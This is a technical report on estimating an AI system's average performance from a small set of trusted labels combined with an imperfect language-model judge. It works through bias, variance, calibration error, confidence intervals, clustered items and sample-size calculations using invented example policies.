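# Estimating how good a policy is from few labels and an imperfect judge: variance, bias and calibration

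## What is being estimated, and from what data

Policy evaluation means estimating how well a system performs on average. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions, but it now covers anything that produces responses or actions. Usually, the policy is a language model together with its prompt, settings and tools. Changing the prompt therefore creates a different policy, which may perform differently.

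Trustworthy evidence about a policy is slow or expensive to collect. For example, a physician has to read the medical answers, or a company has to wait and see whether its customers come back. Evaluators often have only a few hundred trusted scores, so they add a judge, usually another language model, that can score thousands of responses cheaply. The judge makes mistakes, some of them consistently in one direction. The statistical problem is to combine both kinds of score into one estimate of the policy's performance, with a reliable margin of error.

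The practice is common enough to have official guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators in its *Best Practice* (2026) to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Deciding how to use that sample is the harder part.

### The target

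A label is a score from the trusted source, in the simplest case 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The policy value, θ, is the mean label that the policy's responses would receive over the intended population of prompts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) writes this as V(π) = E[Y(π)], where π is the policy and Y the label. With 0/1 labels, a value of 0.60 means that 60% of the responses would earn a 1 if all of them were labeled.

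θ is never observed directly. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow a distinction from clinical trials. The estimand is the quantity an evaluator wants to know, the estimator is the procedure for estimating it, and the estimate is the number that procedure produces from one dataset. In their framework, an evaluator must state four things to define an estimand: the population, how the data are acquired (including how missing or inconsistent labels are handled), the metric, and how it is aggregated. "The assistant gets 60% of questions right" leaves most of that open, including whose questions they are and whether a refusal counts as wrong.

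Choosing the population causes the most trouble. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses two targets, which are set out in *New Report*, a summary from NIST, the US standards institute that published the work. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A fixed list of questions is occasionally the right target, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. But evaluators mostly care about questions they have not asked yet, and θ is a generalized value of this kind.

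What is being estimated also depends on who provides the trusted labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgement as the truth and assumes that the humans either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule. Landesberg and Narayan use GPT-5 as the trusted source in their experiments. A value estimated against GPT-5's labels measures how GPT-5 would rate the responses, and no statistical correction can make it a measure of what users want.

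### The two data sets and the judge's error rates

An item is a prompt with the policy's response to it. The labelled set consists of m items that have both a label and a judge score, and the judged set consists of n items that have only a judge score. Lee and colleagues call the labelled set a calibration dataset, Landesberg and Narayan call it an oracle slice, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use "golden set" for the labelled data on which they test judges. Only the labelled set can be used to measure how the judge and the labeller differ, and the result applies to the whole population only if the set resembles that population. The safe way to get such a set is to draw it at random, because four hundred hand-picked hard cases would show only how the judge behaves on hard cases.

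When label and judge score are both 0 or 1, two rates describe the judge. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly good responses that it accepts. Specificity, q0, is the share of truly bad responses that it rejects. Youden's J combines them:

J = q1 + q0 − 1

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces the index J to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. A judge with a J below 0 does worse than chance, so reversing its verdicts would make it useful.

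J is how much a judge's expected score rises when a good response replaces a bad one. A judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 accepts a bad response with probability 0.30 and a good one with probability 0.90, so J is 0.60. Collot and colleagues therefore describe J as a slope. If two policies truly differ by 10 points, and this judge has the same error rates on both, its scores will differ by 6 points.

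Plain accuracy, the share of items on which the judge and labeller agree, does not have this property. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a safety policy. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, so its J is 0.61. A second judge catches 57% and clears 92%, which gives it a lower J of 0.49 but a higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85. A judge that cleared every response would have the highest accuracy of the three, 0.917, and a J of 0.

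Fiedler measured two judges on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found values of J from about 0.09 to 0.67. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. So the two rates depend on both the judge and the policy, and an evaluator who reports a judge's sensitivity should say which policy's responses it was measured on.

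### Two policies as an example

Two invented policies make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True value θ | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Judge's sensitivity q1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Judge's specificity q0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.65 |

For policy A, the evaluator has a random sample of 400 labelled items (m = 400) and a further 10,000 judged items (n = 10,000). The evaluator doesn't know the figures in the table and has to estimate them. The judge's rates on A come from the main simulation by Lee and colleagues. Both values of J are somewhat high compared with Fiedler's measurements, so the example favours the judge.

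Even so, the judge's raw scores rank A, the worse policy, first. The judge accepts 66% of A's responses (90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones) and just under 62% of B's. Binette and Reiter call this a rank reversal.

### Bias, variance and coverage

The bias of an estimate is its average over many repeats of the evaluation, each with fresh items, minus the true value. The mean of the 400 labels has no bias. The judge's acceptance rate for A has a bias of 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06, which would remain even with ten million judged items.

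Variance measures how much an estimate scatters around its own average across repeats. For a proportion θ estimated from m independent items, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/m. This is 0.60 × 0.40/400 = 0.0006 for the labels and 0.66 × 0.34/10,000, or about 0.00002, for the judge's acceptance rate. The standard error is the square root of the variance, which puts it on the same scale as the estimate and makes it easier to read. It is 0.024 for the labels and 0.005 for the judge.

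Mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, combines both problems because it equals bias squared plus variance. It is 0.0006 for the estimate from the labels and 0.0036 + 0.00002 for the estimate from the judge, about six times as much. By this measure, 10,000 judge scores give about as accurate an estimate as 66 labels.

With fewer labels or a smaller bias, an automatic rater can be more accurate than human labels. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic data in which the true rate of acceptable answers is 0.733. A hundred human labels leave a range of roughly 0.65 to 0.82. An automatic rater scores 5,000 answers, but its long-run average is 0.70. Those figures imply a mean squared error of about 0.0020 for the labels and 0.0011 for the rater, so the biased rater is typically closer to the truth, though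 its scores are still a poor guide to how far off its estimate might be.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate whose width reflects the estimate's standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. If the 400 labels average 0.60, it runs from about 0.55 to 0.65. Coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. Hofer and colleagues explain that, in the classical reading, the true value is fixed and the probability concerns the samples that might have been drawn.

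The label interval's coverage is close to its nominal level, though the interval is wide enough to also contain policy B's value of 0.64. The judge's interval for A extends only about 0.009 on each side of 0.66, and it almost never contains the true value of 0.60. Collecting more scores makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Its coverage would be about 75% with 100 judge scores and about 2% with 1,000. With real responses, Landesberg and Narayan computed 95% intervals from raw judge scores in 50 repeated runs, and none contained the true value. Lee and colleagues found near-zero coverage in simulation at all but a few values of θ.

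### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this literature. In the first sense, a judge's scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that the labeller accepts 80% of the responses the judge scores at 0.8. The calibration error at a given score is the gap between that score and the mean label of the items that received it. Policy A's judge gives only scores of 0 and 1. Of the responses it scores 1, 82% are good, so that score is too high by 0.18. Of those it scores 0, 18% are good, so that score is too low by about the same amount. The International Network's advice to evaluators to check "the bias and calibration of the grader" is most naturally read in this first sense.

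In the second sense, calibrating a judge means fitting a correction for it on labelled data. Lee and colleagues use the term this way when they refer to a calibration dataset, as do Landesberg and Narayan when they fit a map from judge scores to labels.

Hofer and colleagues point out that calibrating a classifier aims at better predictions, while correcting an estimate aims at a better interval for the quantity being estimated. An evaluator can correct the estimate without calibrating the classifier. For example, subtracting 0.06 from every score that A's judge gives makes the average correct, at 0.60, but accepted responses then score 0.94 when only 82% of them are good. In this report, "calibration error" always refers to the classifier's predictions, while a calibration that someone fits, or reuses for another policy, is a correction to an estimate.

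### Where the error comes from

The standard error of 0.024 for the 400 labels measures only the variation due to which items and responses were sampled. Every interval reflects only the randomness included in its calculation, which is why Fiedler asks evaluators to state what randomness theirs represents.

Ordinary standard errors can leave out much of the variation in a measurement. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the variation due to items, prompt wordings, model settings, judge models and repeated calls to the same model. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that accounted for all these sources. Even the larger standard errors describe only how much the measurement varies. Messing treats the judge's correctness separately,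 because only outside labels can show whether the judge is right.

The sources of error in an estimate based on labels and a judge include the judge's systematic error and the side effects of correcting it. For example, a correction carried from one policy to another may no longer be right on average. Landesberg and Narayan use "transport" for the condition that it is still right on average.

| Source of error | In the example | Mainly adds |
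|---|---|---|
| Which items were drawn | Other prompts would give other averages | Variance |
| Which responses were sampled | Policy A may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time | Variance |
| Who labelled them | A second expert would dispute some of the 400 labels | Variance, and bias if the experts share a leaning |
| The judge's systematic error | The judge accepts 30% of A's bad responses and rejects 10% of its good ones | Bias |
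| Estimation of the correction | The evaluator has only 400 items from which to learn those rates | Variance |
| Use on another policy | The rates measured on A are wrong for B | Bias |
| Selection | Reporting whichever policy scored best favours the lucky ones | Bias |

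## Error from the labelled sample: items, responses and raters

Without a judge, the estimate of θ is the mean of the labels, and its error depends on which prompts, responses and raters were sampled.

### The standard error of a mean of labels

Suppose the m labels are independent and each has variance V. Their variances add, so their sum has variance mV and their mean has variance mV/m² = V/m. For policy A, V is θ(1 − θ) = 0.24, so 400 labels give a standard error of √(0.24/400) = 0.0245 and a 95% interval of about ±0.048 around the mean. The evaluator needs 1,600 labels to halve that margin of error.

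The evaluator doesn't know θ, so uses the observed mean instead. For fractional scores, or labels on a scale such as 1 to 5, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) replaces θ(1 − θ) with the sample variance, Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(m − 1), where sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the mean score. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 technical report used the 0/1 formula even for fractional scores. This tends to make the intervals too wide, because fractional scores vary less than scores of exactly 0 and 1 with the same mean.

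### Prompts, responses and raters

So far each prompt has had one response and one label, but both the policy's responses and the raters' verdicts can vary. Let p be the share of all suitable raters who would accept a given response. The variance of a single label then has three parts:

- V_prompt is the variance between prompts in their average p. It is large when some prompts are much harder than others.
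- V_response is the variance of p among responses to the same prompt.
- V_rater is the average of p(1 − p), which measures disagreement about a single response.

For 0/1 labels the three add up to θ(1 − θ). If the evaluator collects K responses to each of m prompts and shows each response to R raters, with new raters every time, the variance of the mean is

V_prompt/m + V_response/(mK) + V_rater/(mKR)

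Suppose that policy A's 0.24 consists of 0.12 for prompts, 0.08 for responses and 0.04 for raters. (Two raters would then disagree about 8% of the responses.) An evaluator who can afford 800 labels instead of 400 could spend them in several ways:

| Use of 800 labels | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 800 prompts, one response each, one rater | 0.24/800 | 0.0173 |
| 400 prompts, two responses each, one rater per response | (0.12 + 0.04 + 0.02)/400 | 0.0212 |
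| 400 prompts, one response each, two raters | (0.12 + 0.08 + 0.02)/400 | 0.0235 |

Adding new prompts shrinks the prompt, response and rater parts of the error. Sampling another response to each prompt shrinks only the response and rater parts. Adding a second rater shrinks only the rater part, which is the smallest, so it barely improves on the original 0.0245. An evaluator who labels each prompt once can't separate the three parts, but doesn't need to do so to calculate the standard error, because the ordinary formula already includes them all.

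That convenience depends on the new raters. In practice, three experts may do all the labelling, and if one is strict, this affects every label that expert gives. Adding more prompts won't average it out. Suppose experts' overall acceptance rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Three experts who divide the 400 items equally then add about 0.05²/3 = 0.0008 to the variance, which is more than the total of 0.0006 given by the ordinary formula. The standard error rises from 0.0245 to about 0.038.

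### How much the runs differ

Many tests of language models use an automatic check instead of raters, so only the prompt and response parts of the variance remain. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the variance between responses to the same question is 1/6, twice as large. Averaging two responses per question reduces the total variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More responses can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

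The split between variation across questions and variation across repeated responses differs a good deal in practice. NIST compared two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models' performance varied more from question to question on word problems about simple tables than on problems about whether logical arguments are valid, but it varied less when they answered the same question again. Repeated responses would therefore help more with the logic problems, which can't be seen from the average scores.

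Agents carry out tasks in many steps with tools, so they have more opportunities to go wrong. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools) ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one case, two runs of the same agent produced identical text for 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one run searched a single file for the relevant code and failed the task, while the other searched the whole directory and solved it.

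One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview on the scaffold R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. At that success rate, a single run on 500 tasks has a total standard error of 2.1 points, so about half of the variance came from the run and half from the choice of tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller share for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so the run accounted for a bit over a fifth of the total. Even so, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

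An average score can be stable across runs even when results on individual items vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Most of the index's variance came from whether the agent completed the task, and much less came from the judge's scores.

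Individual results give a more precise estimate of the run-to-run variance than run totals do. Wang simulated 100 questions with five responses each and estimated this variance in two ways, from the five run totals and from the variation within each question. The estimate from the totals had a sampling variance about 500 times as large. A standard deviation from ten run totals, like those for the agents above, is therefore rather rough.

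Miller advises against trying to remove the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. In the example with evenly spread chances, applied to true/false questions, temperature 0 would round every chance to 0 or 1. The variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, the same total as before, and repeated responses could no longer reduce it. Changing the temperature may also alter the average being estimated, because the evaluator is then measuring a different policy. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview on another scaffold solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.0 point in both cases.

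### These prompts or the population

If the evaluator cares only about these 400 prompts, the standard error no longer includes V_prompt, because the prompts are fixed. With the split above, policy A's standard error falls to √(0.12/400) = 0.0173 and its interval narrows from ±4.8 points to ±3.4. The standard error for estimating θ still includes V_prompt, because θ also covers prompts that nobody has asked yet.

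NIST's comparison of intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, shows the same distinction. The simple standard error was valid for generalized accuracy but gave intervals that were too wide for accuracy on the fixed benchmark. An evaluator needs repeated responses to get the narrower fixed-benchmark interval, because one response per question can't separate the question's difficulty from chance variation in the answers. NIST also fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which describes each result in terms of the tested model's ability and the question's difficulty. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

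Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous because they make the evidence look stronger than it is. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. That is right for those 500 tasks, but even with unlimited runs, the standard error of DeepSWE-preview's success rate on tasks of the same kind would be about 1.5 points. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for reporting confidence intervals that include only the noise between runs.

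Neither kind of interval allows for an unrepresentative sample, such as last year's prompts when this year's users ask different things.

### Items that come in groups

The standard error also assumes that the items are independent, but they often come in clusters. A reading test has several questions about one passage, and one conversation may supply several items. If the policy misunderstands a passage, it will probably get most of that passage's questions wrong, so the fifth question adds less information than the first.

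Miller uses clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. To the ordinary squared standard error it adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/m²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score on item i in cluster c. When items in the same cluster tend to score on the same side of the mean, the products of their deviations from the mean are positive on average, and the standard error grows. If all items in a cluster had the same score, each cluster would count as one observation.

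The correction can be large. With Anthropic's models, Miller found the following ratios of clustered to ordinary standard errors:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (the same mathematics questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 questions | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Variance is inversely proportional to sample size, so a standard-error ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give the same precision as about 1,030 independent ones. For policy A, suppose the 400 items came from 100 conversations with four items each, and the labels of two items from the same conversation had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, the standard error would be 0.039, and the 400 labels would give the same precision as 160 independent ones.

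Repeated responses to one prompt are a cluster too. An evaluator who collects five responses to each of 400 prompts can't treat them as 2,000 independent results. Miller recommends averaging each prompt's five scores and calculating the standard error from the 400 averages.

With few clusters, even the corrected interval is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated clustered tests with known true values in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (By the central limit theorem, or CLT, the mean of a large sample is approximately normal.) In small samples, intervals based on the clustered standard error contained the true value less often than their stated coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

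### Comparing two policies on the same prompts

If policies A and B answer different prompts, the variances of their two means add. If they answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract one label from the other on each prompt and average the differences. The variance of the estimated difference is then

[Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)]/m

The covariance is positive when the policies tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, as they usually do. A sample with many hard prompts lowers both means, so it changes their difference much less. The noise in the responses doesn't cancel this way, because the two policies produce their responses independently.

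Wang measured these variances for over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two policies of similar quality, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores, which halves the variance of the difference compared with testing them on separate prompts. Wang's data come entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule is less certain for ratings of style or helpfulness.

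After pairing, most of the remaining noise typically comes from the responses, so averaging several responses per problem helps a lot. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. At an accuracy of about 50%, two models tested on separate problems need to differ by 11 points for statistical significance at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging many responses reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

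### How many labels a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of prompts in a paired comparison is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance between prompts in the true difference between the policies, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between responses to the same prompt. K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84, and its square is 7.85.

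To detect a difference between 0.60 and 0.62 with one label per response, an evaluator needs:

| Design | Variance of the difference per prompt | Prompts | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 0.476 | 9,300 per policy | 18,700 |
| Same prompts, correlation 0.5 | 0.238 | 4,700 | 9,300 |
| Same prompts, labels differ on 10% of them | 0.100 | 2,000 | 3,900 |

The last row might describe two versions of a system that differ by one sentence in the prompt. No entry in the table is close to 400 labels. Policies A and B differ by 4 points. With 400 labels for each, the chance of detecting this difference is about 21% with separate prompts and 38% with the same prompts and a correlation of 0.5.

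Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between models takes 969 questions, assuming no response noise and a correlation of 0.5, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. However, Miller miscalculates the paired variance as 1/9 instead of 1/12. With the correct value, the formula gives 727 questions.

Repeated responses are also less attractive when a person has to label each one. Suppose a third of the 0.238 in the table's middle row is ω² and the rest is noise in the responses and their labels. Collecting five responses per prompt from each policy would reduce the prompts needed from 4,700 to about 2,200, but increase the labels needed from 9,300 to about 22,000. The advice to average many responses suits tests that are scored automatically or cases where new prompts are hard to find.

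### Small samples and rates near 0 or 1

The interval used so far, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is called the Wald interval. It treats the mean as normally distributed and computes the standard error from the observed rate. When the observed rate is 0 or 1, the computed standard error is 0, as if the evaluator were certain of the true rate.

This happens often with rare failures. If a policy fails on 1% of prompts, 37% of samples of 100 contain no failures. Each of those samples gives the interval 0 to 0, which doesn't contain 1%, so the coverage of the supposed 95% interval is about 63%. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 400 labels, 67% of samples contain no failures and coverage is about a third.

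Three other intervals avoid the problem:

- The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate value of θ, and keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate.
- The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution without a normal approximation. It drops a candidate if a result as low as the observed one, or as high, would have a probability below 2.5%.
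- The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for θ, usually one that treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S good responses out of m, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + m − S), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

| Method | 240 of 400 good | 19 of 20 good | 0 failures in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 55.2–64.8% | 85.4–104.6% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 55.1–64.7% | 76.4–99.1% | 0–0.95% |
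| Exact | 55.0–64.8% | 75.1–99.9% | 0–0.92% |
| Bayesian | 55.1–64.7% | 76.2–98.8% | 0.01–0.92% |

With policy A's 400 labels, the choice of interval hardly matters. With 20 labels, the Wald interval includes impossible values above 100%, and its lower end is about nine points too high.

Bowyer and colleagues tested all four in simulation. At 100 labels, the 95% Wald interval covered the true value 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer labels. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times, also undercovered. The exact interval was wider than necessary, so they recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true values from the same flat distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as high as the Wald interval's.

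*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports similar numbers. In simulated 0/1 data with 15 items, coverage was 72% for a standard interval based on the t distribution, 69% for the bootstrap and 96% for the Wilson interval. At 100 items, the first two were still at only 91%. The standard interval did better on data from real evaluations, with 86% coverage at 15 items and 95% at 100. Since the Wilson interval takes no extra work, there is little reason to use the Wald interval for a single proportion.

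### No failures in 400 items

Suppose all 400 items pass a safety check. The evaluator can't conclude that the policy never fails, but can say how high the failure rate might plausibly be. If the true rate is f, the probability of 400 independent passes is (1 − f)^400. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) = 0.0075

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.75%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of items. A policy with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures in the sample. The exact interval in the table ends at 0.92% because it is two-sided and leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side, whereas this bound leaves 5% on one side.

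With a bound of 0.75%, a service that handles a million requests a day could still have 7,500 failures a day. An evaluator needs about 3,000 items without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%. One failure in the 400 items raises the bound from 0.75% to about 1.2%. The calculation assumes that the items are independent draws from the population and that the labels are correct. If the raters miss half of the failures, the 0.75% bound doubles to 1.5%.

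### Mistakes in the labels

Let g be the share of responses that are truly good, and suppose that raters flip a fraction e of the labels at random, in both directions. The mean label is then

θ = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(g − ½)

This is the equation Fiedler uses for a judge's errors, with sensitivity and specificity both set to 1 − e. Random mistakes pull the estimate toward one half. With 5% of labels flipped, a true share of 0.60 becomes 0.59, but a true share of 0.99 becomes 0.94, so a policy that fails on 1% of prompts appears to fail on about 6%. More labels reduce the variance of the estimate but not this bias.

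Rater error also shrinks differences between policies. The 4-point gap between A and B becomes 3.6 points, and an evaluator needs about 23% more labels to detect it. If raters accept bad responses more often than they reject good ones, their errors pull measured scores toward a value above one half and inflate a poor policy's score the most.

Using several raters per response can reduce this bias if their mistakes are independent, but adding more items can't. When three raters are each independently wrong 5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time.

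Correcting for raters' mistakes afterwards is harder, because the system under test may share them. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, consider binary classifiers evaluated against human labels that are 90% correct. A perfect classifier agrees with 90% of those labels. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% can also agree with 90% of them, if it makes the same mistake as the raters on every mislabelled item. So even an evaluator who knows the raters' exact error rate can't tell the two classifiers apart without an assumption about how the classifier's errors relate to the raters'.

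### When there is no single true label

The calculation with flipped labels assumes that each response is either good or bad, and that when raters disagree, at least one is mistaken. This makes sense for judging whether a scan shows a tumour, but raters who disagree about whether a joke is funny may all be right.

Resnick and colleagues recommend that evaluators in such cases score a system against one rater at a time and average the scores. Taking the majority vote first changes what the score means. If each of a policy's responses would please 60% of raters, the expected mean of the individual labels is 0.60 with any number of raters. By majority vote, a panel of three would accept about 65% of the responses, and a very large panel would accept all of them. The large panel's score would then no longer reflect the disagreement, even though 40% of users would still dislike each response.

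They make the same recommendation when a true answer exists but an error on an obvious case does more harm than an error on a borderline one. The difficult case is when a true answer exists, every error is equally harmful and nobody can find out the truth. Resnick and colleagues show that no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score in this case, and that a panel of three can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly.

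### More items or more raters

According to the variance formula, a plain mean has the lowest variance for a given budget when each item is labelled once, provided new items cost nothing beyond their labels. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) confirms this for rankings of translation systems. At the same cost, studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

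The answer can change when items are expensive to prepare. Suppose preparing an item costs as much as c labels. With policy A's split of the variance, adding a second rater per item is better than adding more items only if c is above 10. If disagreement between raters made up half of the variance, the threshold would be 2. A realistic medical case that takes a specialist an hour to write might well cost that much, but a prompt from a server log would not.

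*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports simulations based on seven datasets in which, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could make comparisons more reproducible than collecting fewer per item on more items. Concentrating responses on fewer items can't make a plain mean of independent labels more reproducible, so the result presumably depends on the metrics, some of which first combine the responses to each item. An evaluator who uses such a metric should simulate the labelling design before buying labels.

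*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items and found that evaluators needed a larger budget to obtain significant results. The best number of raters per item also rose, from 40 to 100 on DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments. When estimating a mean, an evaluator can get much of the benefit by spreading the same number of labels over more people. If 20 experts label 20 items each, instead of three experts labelling everything, policy A's standard error falls from 0.038 to 0.027 with the same 400 labels.

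## How a judge's calibration error becomes bias

Policy A's judge overstates its value by 0.06, however many responses it scores. That figure follows from the judge's calibration errors.

### The bias of an average score

Let S be the judge's score for a response, between 0 and 1, and Y the label. The residual is Y − S. Across the policy's responses, the expected value of the average judge score is E[S] and the policy value θ is E[Y], so

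bias = E[S] − E[Y] = −E[Y − S]

The bias is therefore minus the mean residual. To connect this with calibration, group the responses by score and write c(s) for the mean label of those with score s. The calibration error at s is s − c(s). Averaging within each group first doesn't change the overall average, so

bias = Σ_s P(S = s) × (s − c(s))

The bias is the average of the signed gaps, weighted by how often the judge gives each score to this policy. For policy A, the judge scores 66% of the responses 1, which is too high by 0.182 on average, and the other 34% 0, which is too low by 0.176 on average. The bias is therefore 0.66 × 0.182 − 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06.

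Both the frequencies and the mean labels depend on the policy, so a judge can be calibrated for one policy and biased for another. As an extreme case, suppose a judge gives every response 0.60. It is perfectly calibrated and unbiased for policy A, even though its scores don't distinguish good responses from bad ones, but its estimate for policy B is 0.04 too low.

### False accepts and false rejects

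When the judge's scores are only 0 or 1, the residual is −1 for a bad response that the judge accepts, +1 for a good response that it rejects, and 0 otherwise. The bias is then the share of false accepts minus the share of false rejects:

bias = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)θ

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True value θ | 0.600 | 0.640 |
| False accepts | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120 | 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.072 |
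| False rejects | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 | 0.15 × 0.64 = 0.096 |
| Bias | +0.060 | −0.024 |
| Expected judge score | 0.660 | 0.616 |

Policy B is better by 0.040, but the judge scores A higher by 0.044. With 10,000 scores for each policy, the standard error of this difference is about 0.007, so the wrong ranking would look statistically certain.

The ranking flips because the judge's error rates differ between the policies. If the judge had A's error rates on both, B's expected score would be 0.684, and B would correctly come first. The individual scores would still be wrong, though. Lee and colleagues show that the bias with fixed error rates is zero at only one value of θ,

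θ = (1 − q0)/[(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)]

For A's error rates, this is 0.75. The judge overrates policies below that value, because they produce many bad responses that it can accept by mistake, and underrates policies above it. A policy with a true value of 0.20 would score 0.42 on average, and one with a true value of 0.95 would score 0.87.

More scores can't remove the bias, so for policy A, 67 labels give a more accurate estimate than any number of uncorrected judge scores. For policy B, the bias is smaller, so it takes about 400 labels. An evaluator who has only the judge's scores can't tell which case applies.

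### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of how badly calibrated a set of scores is, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gaps without their signs:

ECE = Σ_s P(S = s) × |s − c(s)|

Gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the bias but not in the ECE, so the size of the bias is never greater than the ECE. For policy A, the ECE is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, three times the bias. The two are equal when all the gaps have the same sign, as with a judge that is too generous at every score. But a policy with a true value of 0.75 and A's error rates would have an ECE of 0.15 and no bias.

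Overconfidence often cancels in this way when a judge compares two policies. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When choosing the better of two responses, Solar Decide gave its choice an average probability of 90% but was right only 67% of the time, and its ECE was 0.25.

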